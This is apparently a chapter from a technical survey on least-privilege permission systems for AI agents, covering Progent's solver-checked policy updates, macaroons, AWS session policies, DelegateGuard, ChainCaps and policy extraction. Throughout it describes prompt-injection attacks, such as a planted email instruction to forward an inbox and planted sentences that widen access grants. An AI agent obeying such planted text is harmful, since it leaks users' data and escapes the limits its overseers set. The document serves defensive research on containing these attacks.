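This applies to rules such as "never output a program that would eventually delete a file". The proof gives no error rate for ordinary use, so it does not show that guards fail often. It also does not apply if answers have a maximum length, because a program could in principle check them against a finite list, though the list would be far too long to write.

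Nobody has defined exactly what Alder's rule about the discount forbids, which is a more practical problem. It is unclear, for example, whether "your costs may fall next year" reveals the negotiation. Amer and colleagues point out that a policy has a definite set of forbidden outputs only once someone has specified it. For rules that depend on meaning, they recommend stating an acceptable error rate for a particular kind of use and attacker. Alder's directors could accept such a rate for the discount and still insist on a ceiling with no exceptions between Alder and Birch.

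## Permission policies that a model writes and updates

A model can write permission rules for a program to enforce, instead of judging each request itself. The program applies the rules the same way every time, whatever text the agent has read. But the model has to read text to decide what the rules should be, so untrusted text may still lead it to change a rule in a way that widens access.

### Why one policy cannot suit every task

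*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an email agent to show that any fixed policy is too broad for some tasks or too narrow for others. The agent needs a tool for sending email when its user asks it to "email Alice an update", but not when the user asks it to summarise unread emails. If it has the tool while summarising, an instruction hidden in one of those emails could make it send the rest to a stranger. *Contextual Agent Security* (Bagdasaryan, 2025) makes the same point about deleting email, which may be right or wrong depending on the email's contents and the user's goal. Similarly, the support assistant must be able to email an outside accountant for the bookkeeper, but it has no reason to email anybody when the engineer asks for a summary of open tickets.

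A model could write a separate policy for each request. This works well if the request shows which tools the agent will need, but sometimes the agent finds out only while doing the task. In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email, so nobody knows which tools are necessary until the agent has opened it. The text that justifies new permissions therefore arrives in a tool's output, as do an attacker's instructions. The agent can't finish the task if the system ignores tool output, but if the system trusts it, anyone who can email the user can obtain permissions.

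*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) describes a defence that fixes the policy before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written, and enforces it while the model generates its output. If the policy is sound, an attacker who knows it can at most steer the agent among the actions it allows. Unless a language model selected the policy, no attack succeeded in the tests, even when the attacks adapted to the defence. When a language model did select it, adaptive attacks succeeded in about 10 per cent of the banking scenarios and in none of the other three groups of scenarios.

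*ToolFence* (2026) accepts more of the second drawback. It turns the user's request into an initial set of permissions, and if these don't cover a legitimate next step, a runtime judge can grant more. The judge's approval works like the OR in a combined gate, because a mistaken approval adds access that the initial permissions did not include.

In Progent, a model may propose any change to the permission policy, and a program that does not interpret natural language checks whether the change adds permissions.

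### Rules over tools and arguments

Progent sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against the current policy. Each rule in the policy allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. A rule might allow Slack posts only when the recipient is "alice". Conditions can compare numbers, test whether a value is in a list or match a pattern in text. Forbid rules take priority over allow rules, and Progent blocks any call that no rule matches. By default, it explains the block to the agent, which can then try something else.

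Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A call *c* belongs to *A*(*P*) if and only if

no forbid rule in *P* matches *c* ∧ at least one allow rule in *P* matches *c*.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of available tools. After each tool call, the model may propose a new policy in two steps. It first looks at the request and the call, but not the result, and decides whether the call could make an update necessary. If so, it reads the result and writes the new policy, *P*′. Text in the result can influence what *P*′ contains, but not the decision to write it.

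### Comparing two policies with a solver

Progent applies *P*′ automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that the new policy allows no call that the old one did not. Shi and colleagues call such an update a narrowing, even if it changes nothing. Every other update is an expansion and needs approval. An update that removes ten permissions and adds one is an expansion, because it allows something new. Shi and colleagues also give a looser definition, in which an expansion must make the whole set strictly larger. That would miss a mixed update of this kind, but their algorithm uses the subset test.

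Progent runs the subset test with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a logical formula true. Trying calls one at a time wouldn't work, because an argument may be any number or any text. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that *P*′ allows and *P* does not. Suppose *P* lets the agent read up to 20 recent emails. If *P*′ lets it read up to 10, the solver proves that no number is at most 10 and greater than 20, so the update narrows the policy. If *P*′ lets it read up to 50, the solver can return 21 as a counterexample, and the update needs approval.

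An earlier version of Progent had no such check. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) found that its safety during updates depended on two prompts, and warned that hostile text in a tool result might lead the model to relax the policy. The paper recommended that a second model, isolated from the agent, evaluate each update. According to *NOMOS* (2026), which compares systems of this kind, Progent's third version classifies updates with a solver instead. A solver is better suited to this than a second model because the wording of an email can't change whether one set of calls contains another.

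Progent uses the Z3 solver to compare policies and a different library to enforce them, so the comparison is reliable only if both interpret a policy the same way. If they interpret a text pattern differently, the solver could classify an update as a narrowing even though the enforcing library would allow calls that the old policy blocked. The Spring AI flaws arose similarly, when one component wrote a filter and another interpreted it differently.

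### From an email to Slack

Shi and colleagues follow the to-do list example through five policies. The user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from alice@gmail.com with the subject "TODOs for the week". The tasks are to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account.

| Policy | What the agent has just learned | What the policy allows | Type of update |
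|---|---|---|---|
| *P*₁ | The user's request | Searching for an email with that sender and subject | None, since this is the first policy |
| *P*₂ | The contents of the to-do list | Also reading emails, looking up the user's Slack details and posting to Slack | Expansion, which needs approval |
| *P*₃ | The user's Slack name, "alice" | The same, except that Slack messages may go only to "alice" | Narrowing, which is automatic |
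| *P*₄ | Twenty recent emails, one with a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider | The same as *P*₃ | No change |
| *P*₅ | A refusal from Progent when the agent tried to forward the inbox | The same as *P*₃ | No change |

The attack arrives between *P*₃ and *P*₄. If the model that maintains the policy recognises the planted instruction, it proposes no new permission. If the instruction deceives the model, it proposes a rule for sending email. The solver then finds that the rule would allow calls that *P*₃ did not, and the approver can refuse it. The agent follows the instruction and tries to forward the inbox, but Progent blocks the call because no rule covers sending email. The agent then posts the summary to Slack, as the user wanted.

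The solver cannot distinguish the legitimate update to *P*₂ from the attacker's update, because both are expansions and text in an email prompted both. It stops each one for approval, so the approver has to know that the user asked the agent to follow one particular email and not the others. The approver also has to notice that *P*₂ allows Slack messages to people other than the user until *P*₃ removes that permission, because approving a rule approves every call that fits it.

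Progent guarantees that no text can add a permission silently. Between one approved expansion and the next, the policies satisfy

*A*(*P*⁽⁰⁾) ⊇ *A*(*P*⁽¹⁾) ⊇ *A*(*P*⁽²⁾) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. Every automatic update must pass the subset test, so the result is still a subset of the original after any number of updates. The guarantee does not depend on how well the model resists injection, but each approval raises the limit for the automatic updates that follow.

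### What the experiments measured

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, Slack messages, travel and office work while attackers plant instructions in the data the agents read. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which also wrote the policies. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on another benchmark, ASB. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as without Progent.

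Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could identify the hostile ones without knowing in advance which tools to trust. Rules the researchers wrote by hand stopped every attack.

In all these headline runs, the approver accepted every expansion. The researchers chose this to simulate a careless user, and it makes the results a demanding test of the model. Because narrowings also took effect automatically, the agents would have had the same policies without a solver. The 1.0 and 3.9 per cent therefore measure how well GPT-4o wrote and revised policies while reading hostile text, not the effect of monotonic confinement.

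The researchers also attacked the policy updates themselves, for example by planting instructions to permit the tools that the attack needed. The approver still accepted every update, and attacks succeeded only slightly more often. This is good evidence that GPT-4o resisted those particular attacks, but if one had deceived the model, nothing would have stopped the resulting update.

A further experiment on AgentDojo compared four approval settings:

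| Setting | Narrowings | Expansions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | Not used | Not used | 2.5% |
| Deny all expansions | Automatic | Refused | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Approve all expansions | Automatic | Accepted | 1.0% |
| Manual approval | Automatic | A reviewer decides, after also checking the first policy | 0% |

The first policy accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks, cutting them from 39.9 to 2.5 per cent without any updates. Updates helped mainly by tightening the policy as the agent learned more, for instance by allowing only a specific recipient once the agent knew the name. Only 6 per cent of updates expanded what the policy allowed.

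When policy updates are enabled, monotonic confinement holds from the first policy to the end of the task only if Progent denies every expansion. The agent may then be unable to finish. In the Slack example, Progent would refuse *P*₂, so the agent could read the to-do list but not carry out any of the items on it.

Shi and colleagues based the zero for manual approval on an assumed user with strong security awareness, not on a study of real reviewers. This user would never allow money transfers to just anyone and would reject an expansion that added a malicious address. The result shows that a careful reviewer could make the decisions that stop these attacks, but not how often a busy person would. Zhu and Wang also point out that an attacker can flood reviewers with plausible requests.

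The 6 per cent may also understate how often people would have to decide. In the AgentDojo runs, a general policy already allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools, so agents could use them without an expansion. Two of the three tools that *P*₂ added in the Slack example were read-only.

*The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) uses a separate experiment to show why a low attack success rate is not a guarantee. One defence was a prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in outside content. Another was a gate that blocked high-risk tools unless the platform itself had recorded the user's confirmation. No attack succeeded against either, even when the attacker adapted to each refusal. With the gate, the model output a request for the malicious action in 53.3 per cent of the adaptive cases, and the gate blocked it every time. With the prompt, the model output such a request in 36.7 per cent of cases,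 and preventing a successful attack depended on the model continuing to refuse or to leave the request incomplete. The prompt also stopped all 20 legitimate tasks in the test, while the gate stopped none.

Yin therefore rates Progent's two parts separately. The gate that checks calls is only as good as the rules someone has written, while monotonic confinement has been proved. Testing the proof's practical value would require a model that often proposes harmful expansions, an approver who refuses them, and a count of the legitimate tasks that then fail.

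### When the user is the attacker

Under monotonic confinement, no policy can allow more than the one before it, so the first policy sets the limit for all later ones. Shi and colleagues assume that the user's request is benign and that only the data the agent reads can be hostile. This is reasonable for a personal assistant, because a malicious user could only attack her own inbox. It is less reasonable for the support assistant, which serves many customers, any of whom might want another's data.

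Suppose a dishonest employee at Alder asks the assistant to compare Alder's March invoices with Birch's. The model writes a first policy that allows the invoice lookup for both companies, because the request needs both. If the assistant's database account can read every company's invoices, the employee receives Birch's, even if no injection has taken place and every later policy narrows the first. Monotonic confinement holds throughout, but the restrict-only property fails at the first call.

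The remedy is a limit that the request cannot influence. Let *K*(*p*, *s*) be the set of calls that keep user *p* inside her access ceiling, given the trusted state *s*. The host computes it from her sign-in and the vendor's rules, and runs a call only if it belongs to

*A*(*P*) ∩ *K*(*p*, *s*).

Neither the first policy nor an approved expansion can then give the employee permissions beyond her ceiling, as long as nobody can change *K* through the approval process.

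The task policy can block calls that the ceiling allows. The engineer may see both companies' data, so *K* allows calls for either, and Baig and colleagues showed that an injection can exploit this. If she asks only about Alder, the first policy can limit the invoice lookup to Alder's customer number. If a planted ticket contains an instruction to fetch Birch's invoices, that call then needs an expansion of the policy, which the engineer can refuse.

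*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan) proposes a similar combination for company agents. Each role has a ceiling, a classifier narrows the permissions to fit the task, and further rules prohibit granting certain permissions together. The evidence so far concerns how to write the ceilings and doesn't show how well this design would stop an attack. A synthetic set of 600 workplace tasks, each labelled with the permissions it needs, initially produced 46 violations of the ceilings. Revising the tasks and the company's policy together reduced these to 3.

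Rules about tool calls also cannot replace controls on the data. A rule can check a customer number in the arguments, but a document search takes only a search phrase, and the results depend on what is in the store. The search service therefore has to apply the ceiling itself. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that change only the agent's written answer, so Progent would not stop the assistant from repeating a confidential passage in its reply to the user.

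### What the general policy guarantees

Progent does have a feature that looks like an access ceiling. An organisation can write a general policy (Shi and colleagues call it generic) that stays fixed across tasks and takes priority over the policy the model writes. If *G* is the general policy and *P* the task policy, Shi and colleagues claim that

*A*(*G*, *P*) ⊆ *A*(*G*),

where *A*(*G*, *P*) is the set of calls that the two policies allow together. If this were true, *G* would limit everything the model could permit. The algorithm that combines the two policies does not support the claim.

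For each call, the algorithm checks *G* first. If a forbid rule in *G* matches, Progent blocks the call. If an allow rule in *G* matches, the call runs. If no rule in *G* matches, the algorithm applies *P*. A call that matches no rule in *G* but is allowed by *P* therefore runs under the combination and belongs to *A*(*G*, *P*). But *G* on its own blocks any call that no rule matches, so the call does not belong to *A*(*G*), and the claimed relation fails.

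Let *F*(*G*) be the calls that *G* explicitly forbids. The algorithm actually gives

*A*(*G*, *P*) = *A*(*G*) ∪ (*A*(*P*) ∖ *F*(*G*)),

where ∖ removes the calls in *F*(*G*) from *A*(*P*). The model can never restore a call that *G* forbids. For calls that *G* doesn't mention, though, the two policies combine with an OR, and the model's policy alone can grant access.

The AgentDojo runs are a counterexample. Their general policy allowed certain read-only tools and forbade nothing. Agents could send money or messages only because the task policy allowed it, so those calls were in the combined set but outside *A*(*G*). If the claimed relation had held, the agents could not have completed tasks that required those calls.

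Because the formula includes all of *A*(*G*), the task policy also cannot narrow anything that the general policy allows. Suppose the vendor treats the invoice lookup as a harmless read-only tool and allows it in the general policy. A task policy limiting the engineer's session to Alder then has no effect on that tool. The table compares Progent's algorithm with an intersection, in which both policies must allow a call.

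| Call in the engineer's session | General policy | Task policy | Progent's algorithm | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up Alder's invoices | Allows | Allows | Runs | Runs |
| Look up Birch's invoices | Allows | No rule | Runs | Blocked |
| Email Alder's accountant | No rule | Allows | Runs | Blocked |
| Delete a customer's account | Forbids | Allows by mistake | Blocked | Blocked |

In the second row, a planted ticket succeeds, although the task policy alone would have stopped it. The third row shows why Shi and colleagues may have avoided an intersection, which requires the organisation to list in advance every call a task might need.

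Monotonic confinement still holds in the combined system, because the right-hand side of the formula can't grow if *A*(*P*) shrinks while *G* stays the same. The fault affects only the claim that the general policy is an upper limit.

An organisation can work around this by writing the upper limit on permissions as explicit prohibitions. For Alder's staff, the general policy could forbid any invoice lookup whose customer number differs from the one supplied by the sign-in. The algorithm preserves explicit prohibitions, so no task policy could override this one. However, somebody has to write a prohibition for every tool. If the vendor adds a contract search and forgets the prohibition, the model's policy determines whether the search is allowed, whereas an intersection of the two policies would deny it by default.

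### Policies extracted from documents

Progent's task policies last for one task. Other systems use models to turn an organisation's written rules into a permanent policy that applies to everybody, so a mistake or a sentence planted by an attacker can affect many users for a long time.

*TEXT2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) converts rules written in ordinary English into a graph in the format of Next Generation Access Control, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Users belong to groups such as "doctor", and records belong to categories such as "patient record". A link from a group to a category grants an operation, such as reading, and a prohibition overrides that grant. Habib, Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 714 sentences from four collections of requirements, covering health records, conference management and course registration. It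 extracted between 97.3 and 99.6 per cent of them exactly right.

A separate program then checks, among other things, that every grant in the graph comes from a sentence in the document, that grants don't conflict with prohibitions, and that the links have the right types. Habib and colleagues tested this checker by deliberately adding faults to correct graphs. It detected all 438 structural faults that added or altered permissions, such as a grant with no source sentence, but only 69 of 183 faults (37.7 per cent) that made access too broad in a plausible way.

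Most of the faults it missed widened a grant from one field to the whole record. In the health records, a permission meant for a patient's identifier also covered the patient's password and security question. Such a grant looks correct because it has a real source sentence and conflicts with nothing. Habib and colleagues tried an extra check that flags a grant when its source sentence names something more specific than the grant covers. It caught 114 of 120 such faults and also flagged 2.3 to 5.3 per cent of the correct grants, few enough for a person to review.

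Those experiments used documents that had not been tampered with. Habib and colleagues then planted 24 hostile sentences in the conference-management rules. Some openly granted access, and others were less direct. The model produced the permission that the attacker wanted in 16 cases (66.7 per cent) and a well-formed link that the checker would accept in 19 cases (79.2 per cent).

The checker can't catch this attack because it compares the graph with the document, which the attacker has changed. A grant based on a planted sentence therefore has a matching source. This fits Bhardwaj and colleagues' term self-attestation, since the suspect text is also the evidence for itself. Habib and colleagues recommend controlling who can edit the document, screening it for injections, and having an expert review each grant beside the sentence it came from. They intend the system to be used with such a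 reviewer, so the 66.7 per cent figure measures what would reach the reviewer, not what would take effect. The result still supports Mellafe Zuvic's rule against basing any part of a policy on model output, even in drafts prepared offline.

### Checking a written policy against a ceiling

A solver can also check a permanent policy against limits that people have approved. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) does this for the policy language Cedar. The system breaks the written requirements into small conditions, and a reviewer approves or rejects each one. Before the model writes the policy, the system uses the approved conditions to compute fixed ceilings on what the policy may allow and fixed floors for what it must allow. The solver then looks for violations, and the model revises its policy until none remain.

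On 200 cases with known answers, the policies allowed exactly the right requests in 178 cases (89.0 per cent). When the same model wrote policies directly from the requirements, it got 132 right (66.0 per cent).

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, use the same kind of checks to train and test models. Let *R* be a reference policy and *Q* the set of requests that a check covers. A policy *P* passes the three types of check if

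- ceiling: *A*(*P*) ∩ *Q* ⊆ *A*(*R*), so *P* allows nothing beyond the reference;
- floor: *A*(*R*) ∩ *Q* ⊆ *A*(*P*), so *P* allows everything in the reference;
- liveness: *A*(*P*) ∩ *A*(*R*) ∩ *Q* ≠ ∅, so *P* allows at least one request in the reference.

Without the second and third types, a policy that refused everybody would pass.

One of their examples concerns payments. Finance managers may pay invoices during business hours and at no other time. They normally also need an approved invoice, but not when the request comes from the company's own network. This exception does not lift the restriction on hours. A natural way to write this in Cedar uses two rules:

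1. allow if the user is a finance manager ∧ it is business hours ∧ the invoice is approved;
2. allow if the user is a finance manager ∧ the request comes from the company network.

Cedar allows a request if either rule matches and nothing forbids it, so a manager on the company network can issue payments at midnight, even though each rule looks sensible by itself. The ceiling check for business hours rejects the policy, and the solver can supply a request from the company network outside those hours as a counterexample. Adding a rule that forbids all payments outside business hours fixes the policy.

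Current models make this kind of mistake often. Zhou and colleagues gave 375 requirements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, both from 2026, and allowed one attempt at each. Nearly all the policies were valid Cedar, but only 33.6 per cent of Astra's and 30.7 per cent of Opus's passed every check. Both models were more likely to fail checks for overly broad permission than checks for overly strict refusal. Astra failed 35.7 per cent of the former and 20.3 per cent of the latter, and Opus failed 39.6 and 12.4 per cent.

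RAISE trains smaller models on correct policies and then on the checks they fail. Its version of Qwen3.5-9B passed every check in 46.9 per cent of cases, more than the larger models did. At an earlier stage of training, the same model scored 42.9 per cent. Letting it revise each failed policy raised its score to 64.0 per cent when it received a description of the failed checks and any counterexamples, but only to 45.3 per cent when it learned only that the policy had failed. A vendor therefore has more reason to run the solver on each new policy before deployment than to trust a trained model to write it correctly. RAISE uses the checks for training and testing, but its models write policies without them.

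These checks depend on the ceilings being right, and Vatsa and colleagues describe two ways a ceiling can miss an error. If an action is missing from the requirements, the system creates no check for it, and a rule that allows the action passes. A ceiling can also miss an error when the policy's vocabulary is too coarse. In their example, members of a band may download its album. If the system records only that a user is a "band member", and not which band they belong to, a member of any band can download it. The ceiling uses the same vocabulary as the policy, so no later check can find the error. The vendor would have the same problem if its policy recorded that someone was "a customer's bookkeeper" but not which customer's.

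A planted sentence can also get past the ceiling when the ceiling and the policy come from the same document. Unless the reviewer rejects the sentence, the permission it grants enters both, so the policy passes. Vatsa and colleagues allow a language model to replace the reviewer, but the attacker's text could then mislead that model too.

The vendor can avoid this for its most important limit by writing the ceiling independently of the document. The rule that a customer's staff may read only records belonging to their own tenant is short enough for a person to write and check. A solver can then compare every new policy with it. The solver would reject a planted sentence that gave Birch's staff access to Alder's contracts, but it would accept one that let Alder's clinic staff read about the discount their directors are negotiating, because those documents also belong to Alder.

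## Credentials and labels that can only lose authority

A ceiling in the host's code limits only the calls the support assistant makes itself. The assistant may also hand part of a task to another program that needs some access, such as an agent that drafts emails. If the assistant passes on its own credential, the other program can do everything the assistant can. With attenuation, the assistant instead derives a weaker credential to pass on, which the recipient cannot turn back into the stronger one.

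### Adding a condition to a credential

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a credential that any holder can weaken without contacting the service that issued it. Like a website's cookie, a macaroon works for whoever presents it. It also carries conditions, called caveats, and the service grants only requests that meet all of them.

The signature on a macaroon comes from an HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short string. Anyone with the key can compute the string, but nobody can compute it without the key or recover the key from it. Suppose the vendor's invoice service has a secret key *K* and issues the host a macaroon with a random identifier *id*. Its signature is

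σ₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*).

The host wants to limit the macaroon to Alder. It appends the caveat *c*₁, "tenant is Alder", and uses the old signature as the key for a new one:

σ₁ = HMAC(σ₀, *c*₁).

It then appends *c*₂, "operation is read", in the same way:

σ₂ = HMAC(σ₁, *c*₂).

The host gives the drafting agent the identifier, both caveats and σ₂, but not σ₀ or σ₁. When the agent makes a request, the invoice service starts from *K*, recomputes the three signatures in order, and compares the last one with the σ₂ it received. It then checks both caveats against the request.

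The drafting agent can add a caveat such as "month is March" because that requires only σ₂. To remove *c*₂, it would have to present σ₁, which it cannot compute from σ₂. If it deletes *c*₁ or changes "Alder" to "Birch", the service computes a different final signature and refuses the request. Adding "tenant is Birch" does not help, since no request can satisfy both tenant caveats.

If *A* is the set of requests that the original macaroon allows, and *C*ᵢ the set that meets caveat *i*, then after *n* caveats the macaroon allows

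*A* ∩ *C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₙ.

A model can therefore safely use the bookkeeper's question to write the month caveat, as long as the host has already used her sign-in to add the tenant caveat.

López-Alt (2013) studied the construction formally in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge practical limits. Only the issuing service can verify a macaroon, because anyone with *K* could also forge one. A thief can use a stolen macaroon, although caveats on time and network address reduce its value. A macaroon can also gain authority without changing. If the invoice service later adds a delete function, an old macaroon with no caveat on operations would permit deletion, unless the service blocks old credentials from using it.

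### Session policies at AWS

Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, applies the same intersection on its own servers. A program assumes a role, which is a named set of permissions, and receives temporary credentials. If it supplies a session policy with the request, the credentials carry only the permissions that appear in both the role and the policy. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* gives an example in which the role can list, read, write and delete files in one storage area. The session policy allows only listing, reading and writing, so the session cannot delete files. A session policy cannot grant a permission the role lacks.

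Smolen (2019) describes how Clever uses session policies to guard against its own mistakes. Clever's services hold many customers' data together, separated only by code. Separate AWS accounts for its thousands of customers would have been hard to scale. Session policies narrow a service's role for each session, which limits what a coding error can reach.

The vendor could do the same by having the host assume a role that can read every tenant's files, with a session policy that limits access to Alder's folder. Session policies are optional, so a program that can assume the role again can leave the policy out. The host therefore has to give the model's tools only the temporary credentials, not the ability to assume the role.

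AWS also documents a case in which a session policy is not a ceiling. Let *I* be the role's own permissions, *S* those in the session policy, and *R* those in a policy attached to a resource such as a storage area. If *R* names the role, the session receives *S* ∩ (*I* ∪ *R*), which lies inside *S*. If *R* names the session itself, the session receives

(*S* ∩ *I*) ∪ *R*,

and *S* does not limit *R* at all. As with the misplaced OR in a search filter, the tenant restriction is still present but no longer governs the whole expression. An explicit prohibition in any of these policies does override every permission, so the vendor can restore the limit that way.

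### Passing work to another agent

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, extend attenuation to agents that delegate. A trusted program turns the user's task into a root grant. The grant records who holds it, its purpose, the kinds of data it covers, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many more times the work may be handed on (the depth). A monitor outside the models checks every action against the grant. An agent with grant *G* can create a child grant *G*′ only if

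- purpose(*G*′) is the same as purpose(*G*) or a part of it;
- data(*G*′) ⊆ data(*G*);
- operations(*G*′) ⊆ operations(*G*);
- destinations(*G*′) ⊆ destinations(*G*);
- depth(*G*′) < depth(*G*).

Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to explain why her March invoice rose and to email the explanation to Alder's accountant. The assistant has another agent draft the explanation but sends the email itself.

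| | Assistant's grant | Drafting agent's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Explain the invoice | Draft the explanation |
| Data | Alder's invoices and contracts | Alder's invoices and contracts |
| Operations | Read, rewrite, send, delegate | Rewrite, send |
| Destinations | Bookkeeper's screen, accountant's address | Bookkeeper's screen |
| Depth | 1 | 0 |

If a planted instruction leads the drafting agent to try to send the contract to a stranger, the monitor blocks it because the stranger's address is not among the agent's destinations. The agent cannot create a helper with wider access because its depth is 0. Tricking the assistant into granting the stranger's address also fails, because the assistant's own grant doesn't include it. If the bookkeeper cancels the task, the monitor revokes the assistant's grant and every grant derived from it, so a drafting agent that starts late can do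 nothing.

The monitor blocked all 45 attacks in Tran-Truong and colleagues' basic test and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. Every attack broke one of the monitor's conditions, so this result mainly confirms that the code applies them correctly. In longer runs, agents based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, exchanged messages and could try again after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in nine with it. All nine involved code review, where the permitted destination was a comment that outsiders could read. The monitor does not check content, so it cannot distinguish a harmless comment from one that contains a secret.

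Against 26 attacks designed to get around the grants, DelegateGuard and a fixed list of permitted destinations had three leaks each. In two other tests, DelegateGuard blocked all five attempts to act after the user had cancelled the task and all five attempts to send the wrong data to a permitted destination, while the fixed list allowed all ten.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, add protection against stolen credentials. They work for VotalAI, which sells a related product. Their broker sits between agents and tools and issues a new token each time one agent hands work to another. The token covers only the subtask, expires soon, and works only for the program that received it, whose identity the broker verifies cryptographically. They tested four threats:

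| Threat | What the attacker does | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | Plants text that turns an agent's legitimate authority to another end | The token covers only the subtask |
| Token theft | Copies an agent's token and uses it elsewhere | The token works only for one program |
| Privilege escalation | Plants text that makes an agent seek wider permissions | A new token can only be narrower |
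| Compromised sub-agent | Takes control of an agent that received delegated work | The sub-agent's token covers only its subtask |

All four attacks succeeded against a runtime that gave every agent the same broad credential and left access decisions to the model, but the broker blocked them all. Across 2,000 random scenarios in a synthetic environment, an attacker who controlled a sub-agent could perform 1.5 actions on average under the broker and all 8,100 under the shared credential. Though these figures follow directly from the two designs, they illustrate that adding tools to the environment increases what a compromised agent can reach under the shared credential but not under the broker.

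The protection against theft depends on the programs' identities. Dantuluri and Sundi confirmed that an attacker who can present the victim program's identity can use its stolen token. A confused deputy attack can also use only actions that the subtask permits. An agent with permission to email the accountant could send them the wrong clause, and a check on the token alone would allow it.

### Attaching the limit to the data

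A limit on an agent is less useful if nobody knows what its messages contain. In DelegateGuard's harder tests, the agent itself declared which kinds of data a message carried, so a compromised agent could declare none. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a proxy between the agent and its tools to track the data. This is meant to stop individually permitted calls from together producing a forbidden result, such as sending a summary of a salary spreadsheet to a distribution list.

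The proxy gives each value a budget, which is the set of destinations that the value may still reach. Files called manifests set the starting budget for each data source and an upper limit, Pass(*t*), on the budget of anything that tool *t* produces. When the tool turns values *x*₁ to *x*ₖ into an output *y*, the proxy computes

*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ).

Suppose the vendor's manifest lets Alder's invoices go to the bookkeeper's screen or to the accountant, its contracts only to her screen, and public price lists anywhere. If the summarising tool adds no limit of its own, a summary of all three has the budget

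{screen, accountant} ∩ {screen} ∩ {anywhere} = {screen}.

The assistant can show her the explanation but cannot email it to the accountant. Translating or shortening it makes no difference, because each new version inherits the budget's restrictions. The assistant could write another explanation from the invoices alone, or someone with the authority could deliberately release this one.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, without such a release, a value can reach a destination only if every source that contributed to it had that destination in its starting budget. Every later step intersects these budgets, so no step can add a destination. The proof assumes that the manifests are correct and that the proxy can observe the data movements.

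Tracking is harder with a language model because the proxy cannot tell which parts of the context influenced an output. The proxy therefore keeps one budget for the entire context and intersects it with the budget of each item that enters. For example, once the assistant has read a contract, it cannot email the accountant even an unrelated invoice. On difficult legitimate tasks, this approach caused false alarms in 45 per cent of cases. Resetting the context budget between tasks reduced that to 20 per cent, but a reset is safe only if the model's context no longer contains the earlier data.

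The main test used 82 tasks and five models. ChainCaps reduced the attack success rate from between 25 and 68 per cent, depending on the model, to between 0 and 4.8 per cent. The agents still completed 96 to 100 per cent of the legitimate tasks. The attacks that still succeeded mostly used routes that the proxy could not fully observe, such as writing a script to run later.

### Combining the policies of a whole chain

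*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) computes a chain's limits before any tool runs. Each tool's policy sets a sensitivity level (public, internal, confidential or restricted), a list of permitted network zones and a maximum session length, and it may ban sending data outside. The chain's policy uses the highest sensitivity level, the shortest session length and only the network zones that all the tools share, and it bans sending data outside if any tool's policy does.

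When a tool joins a chain, the chain's policy stays the same or becomes stricter in every respect, because adding a number to a list cannot lower its maximum or raise its minimum, and adding a set cannot enlarge an intersection. The whole chain still needs checking each time. For example, if three tools may run in zones {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C} respectively, every pair shares a zone, but no zone is allowed for all three.

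The same rule applies to data during the session. If an agent reads confidential salaries that must stay inside the company, the session remains confidential from then on. When the agent later tries to upload a file to an external service, the system blocks the upload and ends the session, even if the file has nothing to do with salaries.

Schneider and colleagues measured how restrictive this is with 16 policies for 32 tools. The stricter of two modes requires every tool in a chain to have clearance for the most sensitive data in it. The looser mode lets tools with different clearance levels work together inside the organisation but still keeps sensitive data away from tools that send data outside it.

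| | Pairs of policies rejected | Groups of three rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter mode | 79.2% | 95.5% |
| Looser mode | 42.5% | 60.5% |

These are shares of all possible combinations, not of attacks or of tasks anyone wanted to do, and a different mix of policies would change them. Still, of the 95 pairs that the stricter mode rejected, 44 failed only because the two policies had different sensitivity levels, and the looser mode allowed those 44. For example, the stricter mode stopped a planning tool with internal clearance from working with a confidential database, even though neither sent anything outside.

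Lists of destinations, as in ChainCaps, can be more precise than a single scale. If one document may go to Alder's accountant but not its lawyer, and another to the lawyer but not the accountant, neither document is simply more sensitive than the other. With *m* destinations, exact labels would need 2*ᵐ* values, one for each possible set of destinations, while a budget needs only *m* yes-or-no entries. However, somebody has to fill in those entries correctly for every source.

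### When the starting label is wrong

Rules that can only remove authority don't correct the mistake of giving a source too much authority at the start. If a manifest wrongly marks Birch's contracts as public, a summary of them can be sent anywhere, even though every later step follows the rules. Like other mistakes that grant too much authority, this one may go unnoticed in normal use.

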